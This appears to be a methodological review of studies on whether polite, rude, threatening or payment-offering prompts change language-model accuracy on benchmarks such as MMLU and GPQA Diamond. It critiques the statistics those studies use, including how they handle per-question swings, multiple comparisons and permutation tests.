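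Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, also based their intervals on question-by-question differences. They gave three models 1,446 questions from six MMLU subjects, ten times each in three tones. Of the 54 comparisons within single subjects, four were significant, and chance alone would produce about three. When the subjects were pooled into sciences and humanities, three of 18 comparisons were significant. The strongest result was for Llama 4 Scout, which scored 1.9 points lower on humanities questions when the prompt was very rude than when it was neutral (interval 0.7 to 3.1). That result would remain significant after correcting for the 18 pooled comparisons.

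Adding emotional language to a prompt also seems to have a small effect on accuracy. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior* (2026), the change was less than 2% for every emotion tested. Tone may matter more for the style of an answer. In *No Universal Courtesy* (2026), Rohit Kumar rated replies on qualities such as clarity, depth and conciseness, and found that polite prompts improved the average rating by up to 11%, though not in every language or model.

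### Which swings on single questions are real?

Accuracy on some individual questions changed much more than the averages did. In the first Wharton report, switching between "please" and "I order" changed GPT-4o's accuracy by 61 points on one question and 63 points in the opposite direction on another. In the report on threats and tips, the largest gain on a GPQA Diamond question was 36 points and the largest loss was 28. On MMLU-Pro, the largest gain was 28 points and the largest loss was 35.

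Some swings like these would occur even if the prompts had no effect. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly and the researcher asks it *R* times with each prompt, the difference between the two success rates has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 + 0.25}{R}}$$

The next table compares the largest swings with those that luck would produce if all 198 questions had a success probability of 50%.

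| Runs per prompt | Standard deviation | Typical largest gain by luck | Largest reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14 points | 39 points | 36 points |
| 100 | 7 points | 19 points | 61 points |

The 61-point swing is more than eight standard deviations, so luck can't plausibly explain it. Meincke and colleagues list the ten largest differences in each direction, with p-values that they didn't correct for the number of questions. After a Bonferroni correction for 198 questions, 17 of the 20 differences are still significant.

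The 36-point swing is much weaker evidence. The 39-point benchmark is too high for some questions, because many real questions have success probabilities near 0 or 1, where luck produces smaller swings. But the swing would miss the corrected significance threshold of 0.00025 even in the most convincing case, where the model got a question right in none of 25 baseline runs and nine of 25 runs with the new prompt. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.0016 for that result. Such a question would need a gain of 44 points to pass, and one with a success rate near 50% would need more than 50 points.

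That calculation covers only one model and one addition. The experiment had 40 combinations of model and addition, or 7,920 differences on GPQA Diamond alone, so large differences were much more likely to appear by chance. The prompts may still have changed accuracy considerably on some questions, but a list of the largest differences can't show which ones.

A permutation test could check this properly:

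1. For each question, pool the 50 answers from the two prompts.
2. Deal them out at random into two groups of 25.
3. Record the largest difference on any question.
4. Repeat thousands of times, and see how often this largest difference reaches 36 points.

Because the test compares the largest observed swing with the largest swing expected by chance, it needs no further correction for the number of questions. A researcher could instead rerun the ten questions with the largest swings, another 100 times each with each prompt. Swings due to chance would mostly disappear.

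The two Wharton experiments also used different temperatures, which may partly explain why the first found larger swings. Meincke and colleagues used 0 for "please" and "I order" and 1 for the threats and tips. At 0, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so if two options are almost tied, a trivial change in wording can switch most of the answers from one to the other. A 60-point swing in accuracy may therefore reflect only a slight change in the probabilities the model assigns to the options.

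A prompt can change accuracy a lot on single questions but very little on average. The 20 listed differences change average accuracy over the 198 questions by 0.4 points, because gains and losses nearly cancel. But this variation in the prompt's effect between questions, which a random slope measures, makes the average effect on other questions less certain. These 20 differences alone imply a standard error of about 0.8 points for any claim about questions outside GPQA Diamond, no matter how many times the researcher repeats each question.

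### A test of reliable change

Clinical psychologists face a similar problem when they judge whether one patient has improved. They calculate a reliable change index, which is the change in a score divided by the standard error of that change, and call the change reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, applied the index to single questions to compare successive versions of a model. Each version answered each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times.

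Accuracy rose by 2.8 points between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3. According to the index, 306 questions improved and 254 got worse. At least half of these 560 changes were 90 points or more, for instance from no correct answers to nine out of ten. Luck would almost never produce a change that large, so the small average gain was the net result of many large, real gains and losses. For a second pair of models, Llama 3 and 3.1, the paper gives conflicting counts of changed questions.

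The smaller changes are doubtful because Cacioli used one standard error for every question. For the Qwen models it was 5.5 points, an average that includes the many questions they always or never got right. With ten runs per version, the standard error for a question a model gets right about half the time is 22 points. The index counts a difference of two answers in ten as reliable, but two sets of ten runs would differ by at least that much half the time even if the model's accuracy on the question stayed at 50%.

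Cacioli also shuffled the version labels to see how many changes would occur by chance, and reports that the number of improvements exceeded the 95th percentile, 299, but the number of deteriorations didn't. Tossing a coin for the direction of each of the 560 changes would give almost exactly the same cutoff. The shuffle therefore seems to test whether improvements outnumber deteriorations, not whether the changes are larger than chance would produce. Randomly reassigning the individual answers, as in the permutation test above, would test their size.

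Switching to a new version of a model may have a much larger effect than adding a sentence to a prompt, so these counts can't be used to estimate how many questions a threat would affect. But they show that ten runs can reveal very large changes.

### Do newer models respond to promises of payment?

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025. The broadest test of newer models is *Artificial Effort* (2026). Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, solving small Sudokus and counting zeros in a table. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all released in February or March 2026.

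Each model did each task 20 times under five prompts. One prompt offered the model 50 cents per correct answer, and another told it there was no payment. Two others matched these but also told the model it was a human participant. The control prompt mentioned neither payment nor people. Average accuracy was between 68.1% and 68.6% under all five prompts.

This experiment pairs models and tasks but apparently not individual puzzles. Software generated a puzzle for each run, and Belotti and colleagues don't describe reusing puzzles across prompts. If the same generator supplied every prompt, there is no systematic difference in difficulty, and with 3,680 answers per prompt the chance differences should be small. Their regression gives standard errors equivalent to about 0.8 points, so an average effect of more than about 2 points is unlikely. (Some of the published p-values are above 1, which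 is impossible, but every estimated effect is smaller than its standard error.)

Gains on some tasks and losses on others could cancel out in the average. Belotti and colleagues found that most differences for a single model and task were within 10 points, or two answers out of 20, and followed no consistent pattern. On four of the tasks, accuracy with the control prompt was already between 90% and 100%, which left little room for improvement. The prompts only promised money, so the result is weak evidence about threats.

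A much smaller experiment seems to show that incentives do matter. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (2025), Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the same kinds of arithmetic problem under two prompts, one praising caution and the other praising confident, concise answers. With the model's reasoning set to high, accuracy was 79.2% with the caution prompt and 66.7% with the confidence prompt. At the medium setting, it was 62.5% with both.

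Each percentage comes from 24 answers, so the 12.5-point gap is the difference between 19 correct answers and 16. Even if the model got those three extra problems right only when the prompt praised caution, and every other result was the same, McNemar's exact test would give a p-value of 0.25. If the model got a quarter of the problems right under only one of the two prompts, reliably detecting a true gap of this size would take about 125 problems.
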